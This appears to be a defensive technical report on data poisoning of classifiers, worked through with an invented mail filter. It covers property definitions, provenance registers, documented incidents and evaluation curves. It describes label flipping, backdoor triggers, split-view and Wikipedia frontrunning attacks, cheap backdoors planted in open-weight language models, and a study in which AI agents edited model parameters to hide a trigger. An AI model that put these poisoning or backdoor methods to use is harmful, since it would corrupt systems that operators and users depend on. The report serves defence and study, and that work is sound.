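# Availability, integrity and accountability of machine-learning classifiers under data poisoning

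## What the properties mean and how poisoning affects a classifier

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with the data from which a machine-learning model learns. An attacker adds, alters or relabels examples before training, so that the model makes either the particular mistakes the attacker wanted or so many mistakes of every sort that people stop using it. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model itself or the updates that modify it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a tool that wrote signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned models for images, language, health records and finance.

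A classifier sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate mail. Poisoning can damage its availability, integrity and reliability, as well as the privacy of the people whose data trained it. It can also make it harder to hold the culprit accountable or to interpret what the model does. Researchers have given several of these terms conflicting meanings. For example, a claim that a defence "preserves availability" may refer to timely access to a service in one paper and test accuracy in another.

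### Training, testing and deployment

The running example is an invented mail filter. Its 100,000 users report messages as spam or legitimate, and every week the operator retrains the filter on 1,000,000 reported messages, about ten per user. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until the model's outputs match the reported labels as closely as possible. The operator then tests the new version on 10,000 messages that staff have labelled by hand and kept out of the training data. The filter gets 9,900 right, so its clean accuracy is 99%. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs that no attacker has altered. If the test goes well, the operator deploys the new version, which sorts live mail until the following week.

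The 100 errors are of two kinds. A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter puts in the spam folder, and a false negative is spam that reaches the inbox. Accuracy counts both kinds equally, so a filter with 100 false negatives scores 99%, the same as one with 100 false positives, even though spam in the inbox is an annoyance and a misfiled message can make someone miss a job offer or a hospital letter.

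All of this depends on the assumption that the data a model meets in future will follow the same distribution as the data it trained on. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues call this stationarity in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). A poisoner deliberately breaks the assumption, and regular retraining makes that easier because every round brings in new data from outside. They also warned that an attacker can steer a system that learns continuously, and that a gradual attack may be hard to notice.

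In the documented cases, the attackers acted after the system's release and relied on its continual updates. Vassilev and colleagues report that around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to mis-train Google's Gmail spam filter so that other malicious mail would get through. At about the same time, users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. In another case, somebody fed near-copies of one family of ransomware to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which then misclassified that family. These incidents are old, and Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. In the invented mail filter, anyone with an account has a little of that control.

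### Kinds of poisoning

Some of the usual names for attacks describe what the attacker can change and others describe what the attacker wants, so one attack can have two names.

In label flipping, the attacker supplies wrong labels for ordinary examples. For instance, a user of the mail filter can report a harmless newsletter as spam. This takes almost no knowledge of the model, but flipping labels at random is inefficient. *SoK*, a 2018 review by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, describes an early experiment on support vector machines, an older type of classifier that draws a boundary between two categories. The attackers had to flip about 40% of the training labels to degrade the classifier, and choosing the labels carefully lowered that figure by about ten percentage points. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Someone who runs 1,000 accounts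 of average activity on the mail filter controls 10,000 of the week's 1,000,000 reports, a poisoning rate of 1%.

Attackers often cannot control how their examples are labeled. For instance, people can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software labels the malware. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker shapes an example's content and someone else labels it. Even correctly labeled examples can harm a classifier. In the 2008 attack on spam filters, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from everyday correspondence. A filter trained on these messages, correctly labeled as spam, learns to treat everyday words as signs of spam, which increases false positives.

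Those spam-filter attacks degraded the model for everybody, which researchers call indiscriminate or availability poisoning. Targeted poisoning changes decisions on a few chosen inputs and uses no trigger. For example, the attacker might want one forged invoice to reach one accountant. This is nearly trivial for an attacker who controls the labels, so researchers have mostly studied the clean-label version, in which the attacker lacks that control. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have tested this version almost entirely on images. Subpopulation poisoning targets a whole group of inputs that share some features, such as every letter from a particular clinic. Larger groups require more poisoned examples, so small groups are easier to attack. The attacker needs to know very little about the model.

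A backdoor is a learned rule that produces the attacker's chosen output whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. In the first published example, from 2017, the researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed those images' labels. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to the category they had picked. Later experiments on face recognition used sunglasses and earrings as triggers. In the mail filter, the trigger could be an odd phrase in a message's footer that makes the filter pass the message as legitimate. The attacker has to act twice, first by poisoning the training data and later by putting the trigger in an input. In between, the filter handles normal mail as usual, so its accuracy on clean data doesn't reveal the backdoor. Clean-label backdoors also exist, but they usually need more poisoned examples.

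The risk of model poisoning depends on who trains the model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three arrangements. In the first, the operator trains a model from scratch on outside data, which may be bad. In the second, the operator fine-tunes a model, downloading one that somebody else has trained and adjusting part of it on new data, so both the data and the downloaded model may be bad. In the third, the operator hands all the training to a contractor. A dishonest contractor can build in almost anything, and the operator can check the finished model only by testing it on held-back examples.

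Federated learning also exposes a classifier to model poisoning. Participants such as phones or hospitals keep their own data. A server sends each of them the current model, each trains it a little further on local data and returns only the changes, and the server combines those changes, usually by averaging them, into a shared model for the next round. If the mail filter worked this way, users' messages would never leave their devices, so the operator could not check the training examples for odd ones. It would receive only a long list of numbers from each device, and a hostile participant could send any numbers it liked. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker usually needs to control a large share of the participants to wreck the shared model's accuracy. A narrower change requires fewer participants, because a compromised participant can boost its own update until it outweighs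 the rest. Most backdoors introduced this way fade once the hostile participants stop taking part regularly.

### Conflicting definitions

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the security property the attacker sets out to violate. In an availability breakdown, the attacker deliberately disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to a system's services. In an integrity violation, the attacker deliberately makes the system perform against its intended objectives and give the predictions the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks restricted or proprietary information, which may be about the training data or the model's parameters and design. Poisoning that degrades the whole model is an availability attack in this scheme, and targeted and backdoor poisoning are integrity attacks.

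Barreno and colleagues had defined integrity and availability attacks differently, using the example of an intrusion detector, a program that watches network traffic for break-ins. An integrity attack gets something hostile past the detector, producing a false negative. An availability attack causes so many errors, both false positives and false negatives, that the system becomes effectively unusable and the administrator may have to switch it off. They also separated causative attacks, which influence training, from exploratory ones, which only probe the learner, and placed every attack on a scale from targeted to indiscriminate. A targeted availability attack makes the system unusable for one person or service.

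The two schemes classify the attack on the clinic differently. Suppose an attacker files false reports until the mail filter sends the clinic's appointment letters to spam. Under the NIST definitions, this is most naturally an integrity violation, since the attack is narrow and the filter now predicts what the attacker wants. Under the 2006 definitions, it cannot be an integrity violation, because nothing hostile got through. It is a targeted availability attack, because the false positives make the service useless to the clinic's patients. Cinà and colleagues stay close to the 2006 usage. In their definitions, integrity fails when malicious activity evades detection while normal operation continues, and availability fails when legitimate users suffer a denial of service.

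Engineers who build dependable computers already had their own vocabulary for these properties. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines availability as readiness for correct service and reliability as continuity of correct service. A system that works whenever somebody checks, but keeps stopping in the middle of a job, is more available than reliable. The paper defines integrity as the absence of improper alterations to the system, and where security is at stake, "improper" means unauthorised.

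That last definition does not fit poisoning well, because every user of the mail filter has permission to report messages. An attacker who files 10,000 false reports through the ordinary button has altered the model using only permitted actions, and an access log would show nothing unusual. A definition based on the classifier's decisions covers this attack more easily than one based on permissions.

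Avižienis and colleagues' treatment of accountability is more useful. They define it as the availability and integrity of the identity of the person who performed an operation. Accountability can therefore fail in two ways. The operator may have kept no record of who filed a report, so the identity is unavailable. Or the record may name the owner of a stolen account, so the identity is available but wrong.

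Papernot and colleagues use "accountability" differently in their review, to mean explaining why a model produced a particular output, and they give transparency as a synonym. Most people would now call that interpretability. An operator could explain a model's outputs well and still not know who poisoned it. Papernot and colleagues also regard availability as ill-defined for a model in isolation and apply the word to the system around it. That seems right, because a file of parameters is neither available nor unavailable until somebody builds a service on it.

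*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a survey of poisoned classifiers, takes the opposite view. It defines availability as a model's ability to perform as expected when something radically disturbs its input data, and judges it by the decision boundary and the accuracy score. It defines integrity as the ability to function according to specified norms in an understandable and predictable way. But the survey separately defines robustness as the ability to behave as desired under disturbance, so it is hard to say what could damage availability without damaging robustness, or the reverse. Requiring "understandable" behavior also makes interpretability part of integrity, although a model can be perfectly predictable and still quite opaque.

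Ramirez and colleagues also promise in their abstract to cover reliability, privacy, accountability and interpretability, but their survey formally defines only integrity, availability and robustness. They give interpretability a paragraph, where they make the good point that understanding a model better helps the attacker as well as the defender. They mention privacy in passing, for example when they describe how people could use poisoning to protect it, by subtly altering their own photographs before posting them so that whoever collects the pictures cannot train a good model on them. They do not mention accountability again after the abstract.

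The terms still have no settled meaning. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, study a newer kind of classifier, in which a language model labels network traffic after looking up similar past records. An attacker can poison those records without touching the model's training. In their paper, integrity means that poisoned records do not dominate what the language model reads. Availability means that the defence does not noticeably lower accuracy or raise false positives on clean traffic, so it measures the defence's side effects. They say their goals parallel the integrity, availability and confidentiality of Avižienis and colleagues, but their third goal is efficiency rather than confidentiality.

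### The six properties as defined here

The table below defines each property as the rest of this report uses it. The right-hand column gives one way each property could fail in the mail filter.

| Property | Meaning | A failure in the mail filter |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Authorised users can get timely and usable service from the classifier | The filter buries so much legitimate mail that people switch it off |
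| Integrity | The classifier decides as intended and not as an attacker wants | Fraudulent mail with the attacker's phrase in the footer reaches the inbox |
| Reliability | Correct service continues over time, and stated confidence matches actual accuracy | The filter works one week and fails the next, or gives 99% confidence to judgements that are right 80% of the time |
| Privacy | The model, its outputs and its training process do not expose restricted information about training records | An outsider works out whose messages the filter trained on |
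| Accountability | Evidence ties an action that affected the model to the party answerable for it | Nobody can establish who was behind a batch of false reports |
| Interpretability | A person can understand why the model made a decision | Staff can see that a letter went to spam and cannot find out why |

This report's definition of availability takes "timely" from the NIST definition and "usable" from the 2006 one. A small fall in accuracy therefore counts as a loss of availability only when it makes the service useless to somebody. One attack can violate more than one property under these definitions, although Vassilev and colleagues draw the attacker's goals as separate circles. The attack on the clinic's letters, for example, violates integrity and, for the patients, availability. The definition of reliability adds a condition about confidence to the engineers' definition, continuity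 of service, because other software often acts on a classifier's confidence. Papernot and colleagues note that an intrusion detector may raise an alarm only when its confidence is above a set threshold. An attacker who lowers the confidence can therefore prevent the alarm without changing the predicted category. The definition of privacy is narrower than in the NIST scheme and excludes theft of the model's design.

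NIST's index of attacks on predictive systems, which include ordinary classifiers, lists no poisoning under privacy. But the text, by Vassilev and colleagues, cites two studies in which poisoning helped an attacker learn facts about the training set as a whole, such as the proportion of records with some sensitive attribute. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) had earlier outlined how poisoning might expose individuals. In its hypothetical attack, the attacker adds malicious PDF files with one author's characteristic features to a malware detector's training data, then checks whether the detector flags other files with those features. The results may leak information about people who wrote files in the training set.

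The NIST scheme does not include accountability or interpretability among the attacker's goals. Vassilev and colleagues do not explain why, though they leave the question of how attacks relate to the other characteristics of trustworthy AI to further work. A likely reason is that attackers rarely want these failures for their own sake. A spammer who hides behind stolen accounts, or hides a backdoor among millions of parameters that nobody can interpret, does so to get spam delivered. These failures still do damage, and an operator can cause them without any attacker, for instance by deleting the records of who reported what.

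### One attack on the mail filter

The attack on the clinic shows that integrity and availability can fail together. The attacker runs 1,000 of the 100,000 accounts and has a poisoning rate of 1%. Those accounts report only messages that imitate the clinic's appointment letters, and they mark every one as spam. After the weekly retraining, the filter treats the clinic's wording as a sign of spam and diverts the real letters. Integrity fails for those letters and availability fails for the patients who depend on them, but hardly anyone else notices. If nothing else changes, clean accuracy falls from 99% to 98.99% when the test set contains one letter from the clinic and stays at 99% when it contains none.

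Poisoning also makes the filter less reliable. Its classifications now depend on how many false reports the attacker files in a given week and how many patients file honest ones, so letters may arrive in March, be blocked in April and arrive again in May. Training on thousands of consistent examples may also make the filter highly confident in its errors, and it could give a genuine letter a 99% chance of being spam.

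When the clinic complains, the operator looks for the source of the false reports. If the weekly training set has no record of who supplied each report, the operator cannot trace them. With such a record, the operator can find the 1,000 account holders, but some may be people whose passwords the attacker bought, so the operator still does not know whom to hold accountable. Blocking all 1,000 accounts would stop the false reports but also punish the owners of the stolen accounts.

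Suppose the operator also has a tool that shows which words drove a decision, and it highlights the clinic's name and the phrase "your appointment". The tool describes the model correctly, but it doesn't show why the model associates those words with fraud. Fraudsters may really have been imitating the clinic, in which case the filter is working as intended but is slightly too strict, or somebody may have poisoned the training data to create the association. A member of staff who sees a plausible reason may well stop investigating.

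Repairing the damage from false reports might expose private information, even if the reports themselves do not. The operator's best evidence against the reports comes from patients who found a letter from the clinic in their spam folder and marked it as legitimate. A file of those corrections with names attached is in effect a list of people who attend the clinic.

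## Recording who can change the training data

After the attack on the clinic's letters, the operator of the mail filter needs to know who filed the false reports. To find out, the operator must already have a register of every way somebody can change the model.

### Listing the routes

To draw up the register, the operator works backwards from the model in service, identifying which files the training program read, which program or person wrote each file, and where they got the material. The operator follows each route back to someone whose own sources it cannot trace, such as an account holder or a contractor. For each route, the operator records who can add or alter material, how often, how much one party can contribute, and what evidence of identity exists.

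Suppose that, besides users' reports, the mail filter now learns from scam messages quoted on web pages, a feed of malicious attachments that several companies share, and messages that a contractor's staff label. It starts from a downloaded language model, and some users' phones train it through federated learning. Its register might look like this.

| Route | Who can write to it | How often | Identity the operator records |
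|---|---|---|---|
| User feedback | Anyone with an account or a stolen password | At any time, with weekly retraining | Account name and sign-up date |
| Scraped pages | Site owners, people who post comments, buyers of lapsed web addresses | At any time before the crawler visits | Web address and time of visit, but no author |
| Shared threat feed | Anyone the feed allows to submit files | Continuously | Name of the feed, which alone knows the submitter |
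| Hired labellers | The contractor's staff | Every working day | Name of the contractor, perhaps a worker number |
| Federated participants | Anyone who controls an enrolled phone | Every training round | Device number |
| Downloaded model | The publisher, and whoever supplied the publisher's data | At each release | Publisher's account name and release number |

Information about who supplied an item tends to be lost when one organization passes data to another. The threat feed's provider may know who submitted a file, but the operator sees only the feed's name. The operator can ask the provider and the contractor to attach a submitter or worker number to every item, and to keep the matching names themselves.

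The 10,000 hand-labelled test messages also need an entry, because someone who can both poison the training data and relabel the test messages to match can keep the damage out of the accuracy score. The operator's own engineers need an entry too, because they can alter the stored data or the finished model directly.

The register should give both the poisoning rate and the number of examples that one party can add. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report that as few as 250 malicious documents can put a backdoor in a large language model. The same number worked on models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger one trained on over 20 times more data. In the mail filter, 250 reports are 0.025% of a week's data, which 25 accounts would normally submit. The result may not apply to a small spam filter,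 but it is a reason not to assume that a large enough dataset will always dilute the poison.

### Attacks that did damage

Few poisoning attacks have caused documented damage. The clearest case is still the chatbot Tay, because both the bad examples and their effect were public.

The VirusTotal case is less clear. It appears in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a copy of the entry, reports that researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family, and that many samples had reached a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, all the samples had the same compile time (when a program's code is turned into a runnable file), and somebody had used a code-altering tool to turn one original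 file into many variants. Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, which keeps an early version of the entry, adds that several antivirus vendors began to classify the files as ransomware even though most would not run.

Somebody flooded a shared feed with broken files, and vendors mislabelled them. The case study also concludes that the samples poisoned the dataset that the vendors' models learn from. This is harder to establish from the labels alone, since a detector may flag a broken copy of ransomware because it resembles the original. Comparing the same detector before and after retraining would settle the question. It is also unknown who sent the files and why. A vendor that received submitter numbers with the files could at least have checked whether one account had sent them all.

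### Attempts with unknown effects

The millions of emails that attackers aimed at Gmail's spam filter are evidence of an attempted attack, but they do not by themselves show how much extra spam reached users.

*Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a more recent and openly political campaign, which began in January 2026. Poison Fountain gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead crawlers collecting training data to computer code full of deliberate errors. Its website says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and an anonymous member told the news site *The Register* that the people behind it work for major American AI companies. When Landymore wrote, nobody knew how many sites would take part or whether AI companies would easily filter the material out. A classifier that never trains on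 code is at little risk from this campaign. However, the campaign shows that a site's legitimate owner may supply the poison, so an operator cannot treat a page as safe just because nobody has hacked it.

Criminals have also exploited model downloads. The blog Hive Security describes a fake copy of an OpenAI model on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The impostor copied the real model's description word for word, and the page recorded over 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. A script included with the model installed data-stealing software on Windows machines. This was ordinary malware rather than poisoning, since the harm came from the script and not from anything the model had learned. But poisoners could use the same route, and a register that listed the publisher as "OpenAI" would have been wrong.

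### Attacks that researchers have shown to be possible

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten large datasets that list image addresses with captions. The dataset's maintainer publishes the list, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying for them, and whoever buys a lapsed one can serve different images under the old captions. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different data. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60 a year, and at least 0.05% for $1,000.

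Carlini and colleagues tested whether anyone still downloaded these datasets by buying six lapsed addresses for each and monitoring the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they served no images, so nobody was harmed. They then trained a model on their own computers with 1,000 images replaced, 0.00025% of the dataset, and changed how it classified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

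Carlini and colleagues' second attack, which they called frontrunning, used Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but people train models on snapshots of the encyclopedia, and Wikipedia took these on a published schedule, copying the articles in order. An attacker could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within half an hour, and edit it just before. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% in the other languages they tested. They made no edits, and they expected that bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below those figures.

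"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a search of two of the datasets it studied for signs that somebody had already carried out the split-view attack. The search found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

These measurements date from 2022 and 2023, and the maintainers of six of the datasets have since added checks. An attacker can also poison training data without buying anything, by posting comments under web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such a comment would end up in a language model's training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters for low-quality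 text. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13%. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset would take comments on roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting could achieve.

Graf and colleagues inserted the comments into stored copies of pages rather than posting them on live sites, so the estimate does not account for moderators who might delete a comment before the crawler arrives. They found that advertisements would not get poison into the dataset, because an advertisement's content never appears in the extracted text. In their training experiments, poison shifted models towards a chosen company's products, but later training on clean conversations removed most of the effect, and larger models kept less of it.

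An operator who downloads a finished model depends more on the publisher's choices than on any commenter's. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* describes the vetting on model-sharing sites as minimal, and several tests have shown that somebody could exploit this cheaply. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, planted one backdoor in five open-weight models (models whose parameters anybody can download) for about $30 in computing costs. The models fixed faulty code correctly, but added a harmless extra line to code from the core of the Linux operating system. They did so in all 613 tests on Linux code and in none of the 328 tests on other code. Mada's employer, AISLE, sells security software for such models, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but Mada describes the test in enough detail for others to check it.

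Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (July 2026) describes a similar test that cost under $100 and took about an hour. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), the researcher was Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead coding assistants to run an attacker's commands.

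Those models write code, but *TrojanMaxxing* (Bagchi, 2026) describes an attack on models that do a classifier's job. AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 inspected and edited the parameters of models that process images and text, and designed a trigger too faint to see. The backdoor worked in 93% to 100% of attempts on content moderation, and the models stayed accurate on clean inputs. Because the agents did no training, even a perfect record of the training examples would contain no trace of the attack, so the register has to cover the parameters as well.

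The attacks work when researchers try them, but according to Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026), there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This lack of evidence is somewhat reassuring, but it would be more so if people had good ways to detect a hidden backdoor.

### What practitioners know

A register of who can change the training data exists only if someone thinks to keep one. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals about attacks on machine learning. Those with education or work experience in security were more likely to be concerned (p = 0.017 and 0.035). A background in machine learning was not significantly linked to concern.

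I would not rely on this much, because with six comparisons the usual correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, and neither security result meets it.

 The participants also came forward themselves, some of them at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests.

Kakkad and colleagues cite larger studies with similar findings. Interviews at 28 organisations found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. A study of 72 practitioners found low awareness of security and privacy threats because practitioners put functionality first, and another with 21 participants attributed low awareness to a lack of exposure to the attacks and the relevant tools. These studies covered skills and concern, but did not establish how many operators could list who writes to their training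 data.

### What a useful record contains

The register describes routes in general. To investigate a particular failure, the operator also needs a record of which data came in by each route and which model was trained on it. The mail filter's operator could build this record in five steps.

1. Compute a hash of every report as it arrives. A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string. With SHA-256, a common method, each hash takes 32 bytes, so a week's 1,000,000 reports need only 32 megabytes.
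2. Give each week's dataset a version. The operator lists the hashes of all the reports in it, with their labels, and computes a hash of the list. Any later addition, removal or relabelling changes that final hash.
3. Attach a signed statement of origin that gives the source, the date and the way the labels came about. The supplier signs with a secret key, and anybody with the matching public key can check the signature.
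4. Link the dataset to the model. A further signed statement ties the dataset's version to the training code, the settings, the downloaded starting model and a hash of the finished parameters.
5. Enter all of this in a tamper-evident log. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain after it. The operator could still rebuild the whole chain, so it should give the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor, every week.

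When the clinic complains, the operator can identify the exact dataset used to train the model in service and find the 10,000 reports that imitate the clinic's letters. When the poison looks less like its target, it is harder to tell which examples caused an error, and the operator needs the traceback methods covered later.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for much of this. The format extends the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, to AI systems. Training datasets go into a "data pack", and signed links connect the pack and the training code to the trained system, its parameters and the software that runs them. The paper contrasts this with model cards, which publishers write about their own models and nobody has to verify. The design leaves open how finely to divide the components. For the mail filter, a single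 hash for the whole week would show that something had changed but not which of the million reports.

Safronov and colleagues list assessing data for poisoning among the uses of their system. It can do this for tampering that happens after the data is signed, but they caution that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure". A signature shows only who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. If the attacker's 1,000 accounts file false reports through the ordinary button, the operator will hash, sign and log every one of them. A publisher who builds a backdoor into a model can also sign it, and the signature will be valid.

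Signing is more useful against changes made after the publisher releases a model. If somebody edits a reputable publisher's model, as Bagchi's agents did, and passes it off as the original, its hash will no longer match the one the publisher signed. Mada so advises people to prefer signed models with a known history. Semgrep goes further and asks for independent auditors with access to the data and the training process. Flyingpenguin's reply, *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, objects to Semgrep's emphasis on how hard models are to reverse-engineer, and argues for a verified lineage, tamper evidence and training that others can reproduce. Despite the title, Semgrep and flyingpenguin both want proof of where a model came from. Reproducing the training would be the strongest check, but a mail operator probably couldn't afford it for a large language model.

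Checking hashes also means losing data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of a dataset of 3.3 million images with what was online in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still there, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match it. Hashes also protect only people who check them, and although two of the older datasets already came with hashes, nearly all the download tools failed to check them.

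When a source changes constantly, it can help to wait before releasing its data. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia hold back each snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimated that extending this delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. The mail filter could also hold reports for a day, but it would then react to new spam a day later.

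### Protecting the people in the record

A record detailed enough to identify an attacker also identifies everyone else in it. The mail filter's log might reveal who the clinic's patients are and who gets mail from a debt adviser or a trade union. The operator might also want network addresses or payment details to discover that one person runs 1,000 accounts, and it would have to collect them from the 99,000 honest users too.

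Pseudonyms reduce the exposure. The operator replaces each account name with a code, so engineers can see that one contributor filed ten reports without seeing who it was. A plain hash of an email address is a poor code, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches, so the calculation should include a secret key. Even then, the reports themselves may identify people, since a letter from a clinic usually begins with the patient's name. The operator also has to choose how long each code lasts. Changing it every week makes it harder to profile a contributor, but it also hides an attacker who files a few false reports a week for a year.

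Limited retention means deleting the link between codes and names after a set time. An operator that deletes the link after 90 days can still identify the accounts behind an attack discovered within a month. If an attacker first uses a backdoor after four months, the operator can still find and remove the poisoned reports but can no longer hold anyone accountable. The law may set some of these retention periods.

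Keeping personal details out of the log avoids most of the apparent conflict between deleting them and preserving a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The operator stores the details separately and logs only a hash of each record combined with a random secret number. When a record is due for deletion, the operator deletes both the record and the number. The chain of hashes can still be verified, and the remaining hash reveals practically nothing about the person.

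With split custody, no single party can identify a contributor. The filter's engineers hold the reports under their codes, and a separate office or an outside trustee holds the key that connects codes to names. In the clinic case, the engineers could remove the reports from 1,000 codes and ask the trustee to suspend the accounts without learning any names. They would need names only to pursue whoever was responsible. This protects users from a curious engineer, but not from an engineer and a trustee who collude. It also slows investigations, and if the trustee loses the key, the codes can no longer be matched to names.

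None of these arrangements solves the problem of stolen accounts, so the operator should investigate any name the trustee provides before accusing anyone.

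## Measuring lost availability and reliability

Records of the training data become useful once somebody notices that the filter has gone wrong. To notice a loss of availability, the operator has to decide in advance how bad the service can get before it counts as unusable.

### Limits on usable service

Suppose the filter handles 1,000,000 legitimate messages a day, ten per user. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it blocks 1,000 of them, so the average user loses one message every 100 days. If poisoning raises the rate to 5%, the filter blocks 50,000, and the average user loses one every two days.

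Accuracy shows the same change much less clearly. Suppose half of the 10,000 test messages are legitimate, and the filter's 100 errors before the attack were 5 false positives and 95 false negatives. If the attack raises false positives to 250 and leaves false negatives unchanged, accuracy falls from 99% to 96.55%. An operator who had promised 95% accuracy would see nothing wrong. The operator therefore needs a separate limit for each way the service can become useless.

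| Measure | Normal value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, as a share of legitimate mail | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Clean accuracy | 99% | 98% |
| Delay that 99% of messages stay within | 1 second | 60 seconds |
| Energy per message | 2 joules | 3 joules |

These numbers are invented, and another service would need different ones. A minute's delay hardly matters for email but would make a card-fraud detector useless. The delay limit covers 99% of messages because the average delay can be low even when thousands of people are waiting.

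The test set also has to be large enough to show that the filter has crossed a limit. With 5,000 legitimate test messages and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the operator expects five false positives but could easily get two or nine by chance. Those counts are too small to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, though the higher rate would block another 1,000 messages a day. With 100,000 legitimate test messages, the expected counts at the two rates are 100 and 200, which are easy to tell apart.

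### Drawing a security evaluation curve

A security evaluation curve plots a measure of performance against the poisoning rate. To draw one for the mail filter, the operator takes a past week's reports, adds poison at several rates, retrains the filter at each rate and tests every version on the same untouched messages. The service can tolerate poison up to the rate at which the curve crosses a performance limit.

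For example, the false-positive rate might be 0.2% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and 0.9% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The curve then crosses the 0.5% limit on false positives somewhere between 100 and 500 accounts of average activity. If somebody had already poisoned the past week's reports, the curve would start from a damaged filter and understate the harm from later poison.

Khan and Abusager (2026) report six such curves in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They gave wrong labels to a random share of 8,000 small images, either of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), then trained three classifiers on the images and tested each on 2,000 clean ones. Two of the classifiers, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, separate categories with straight boundaries. The third, a random forest, takes a vote among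 100 decision trees. The last three columns give the fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Classifier and images | Clean accuracy | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| Linear support vector machine, digits | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| Random forest, digits | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression, clothing | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
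| Linear support vector machine, clothing | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Random forest, clothing | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The poison hardly affects the random forest, probably because the wrong labels cause different trees to make different errors, many of which cancel out in the vote. Some of the curves fall and then rise again, but the extra poison is unlikely to have helped. Khan and Abusager used one fixed random seed, and with 2,000 test images, an accuracy of about 85% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 percentage points. An operator should repeat each measurement with several random choices of poison and plot the spread.

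A curve of accuracy against the fraction of labels flipped at random shows the effect of careless labelling, but a competent attacker could do more damage. The curve also misses attacks that don't reduce overall accuracy, which need separate tests.

### The attacker's problem

To find the worst case for a given poisoning rate, researchers write the attacker's aim as a two-level optimisation:

> Choose P to maximise L(V, ŵ), where ŵ is the value of w that minimises L(T ∪ P, w).

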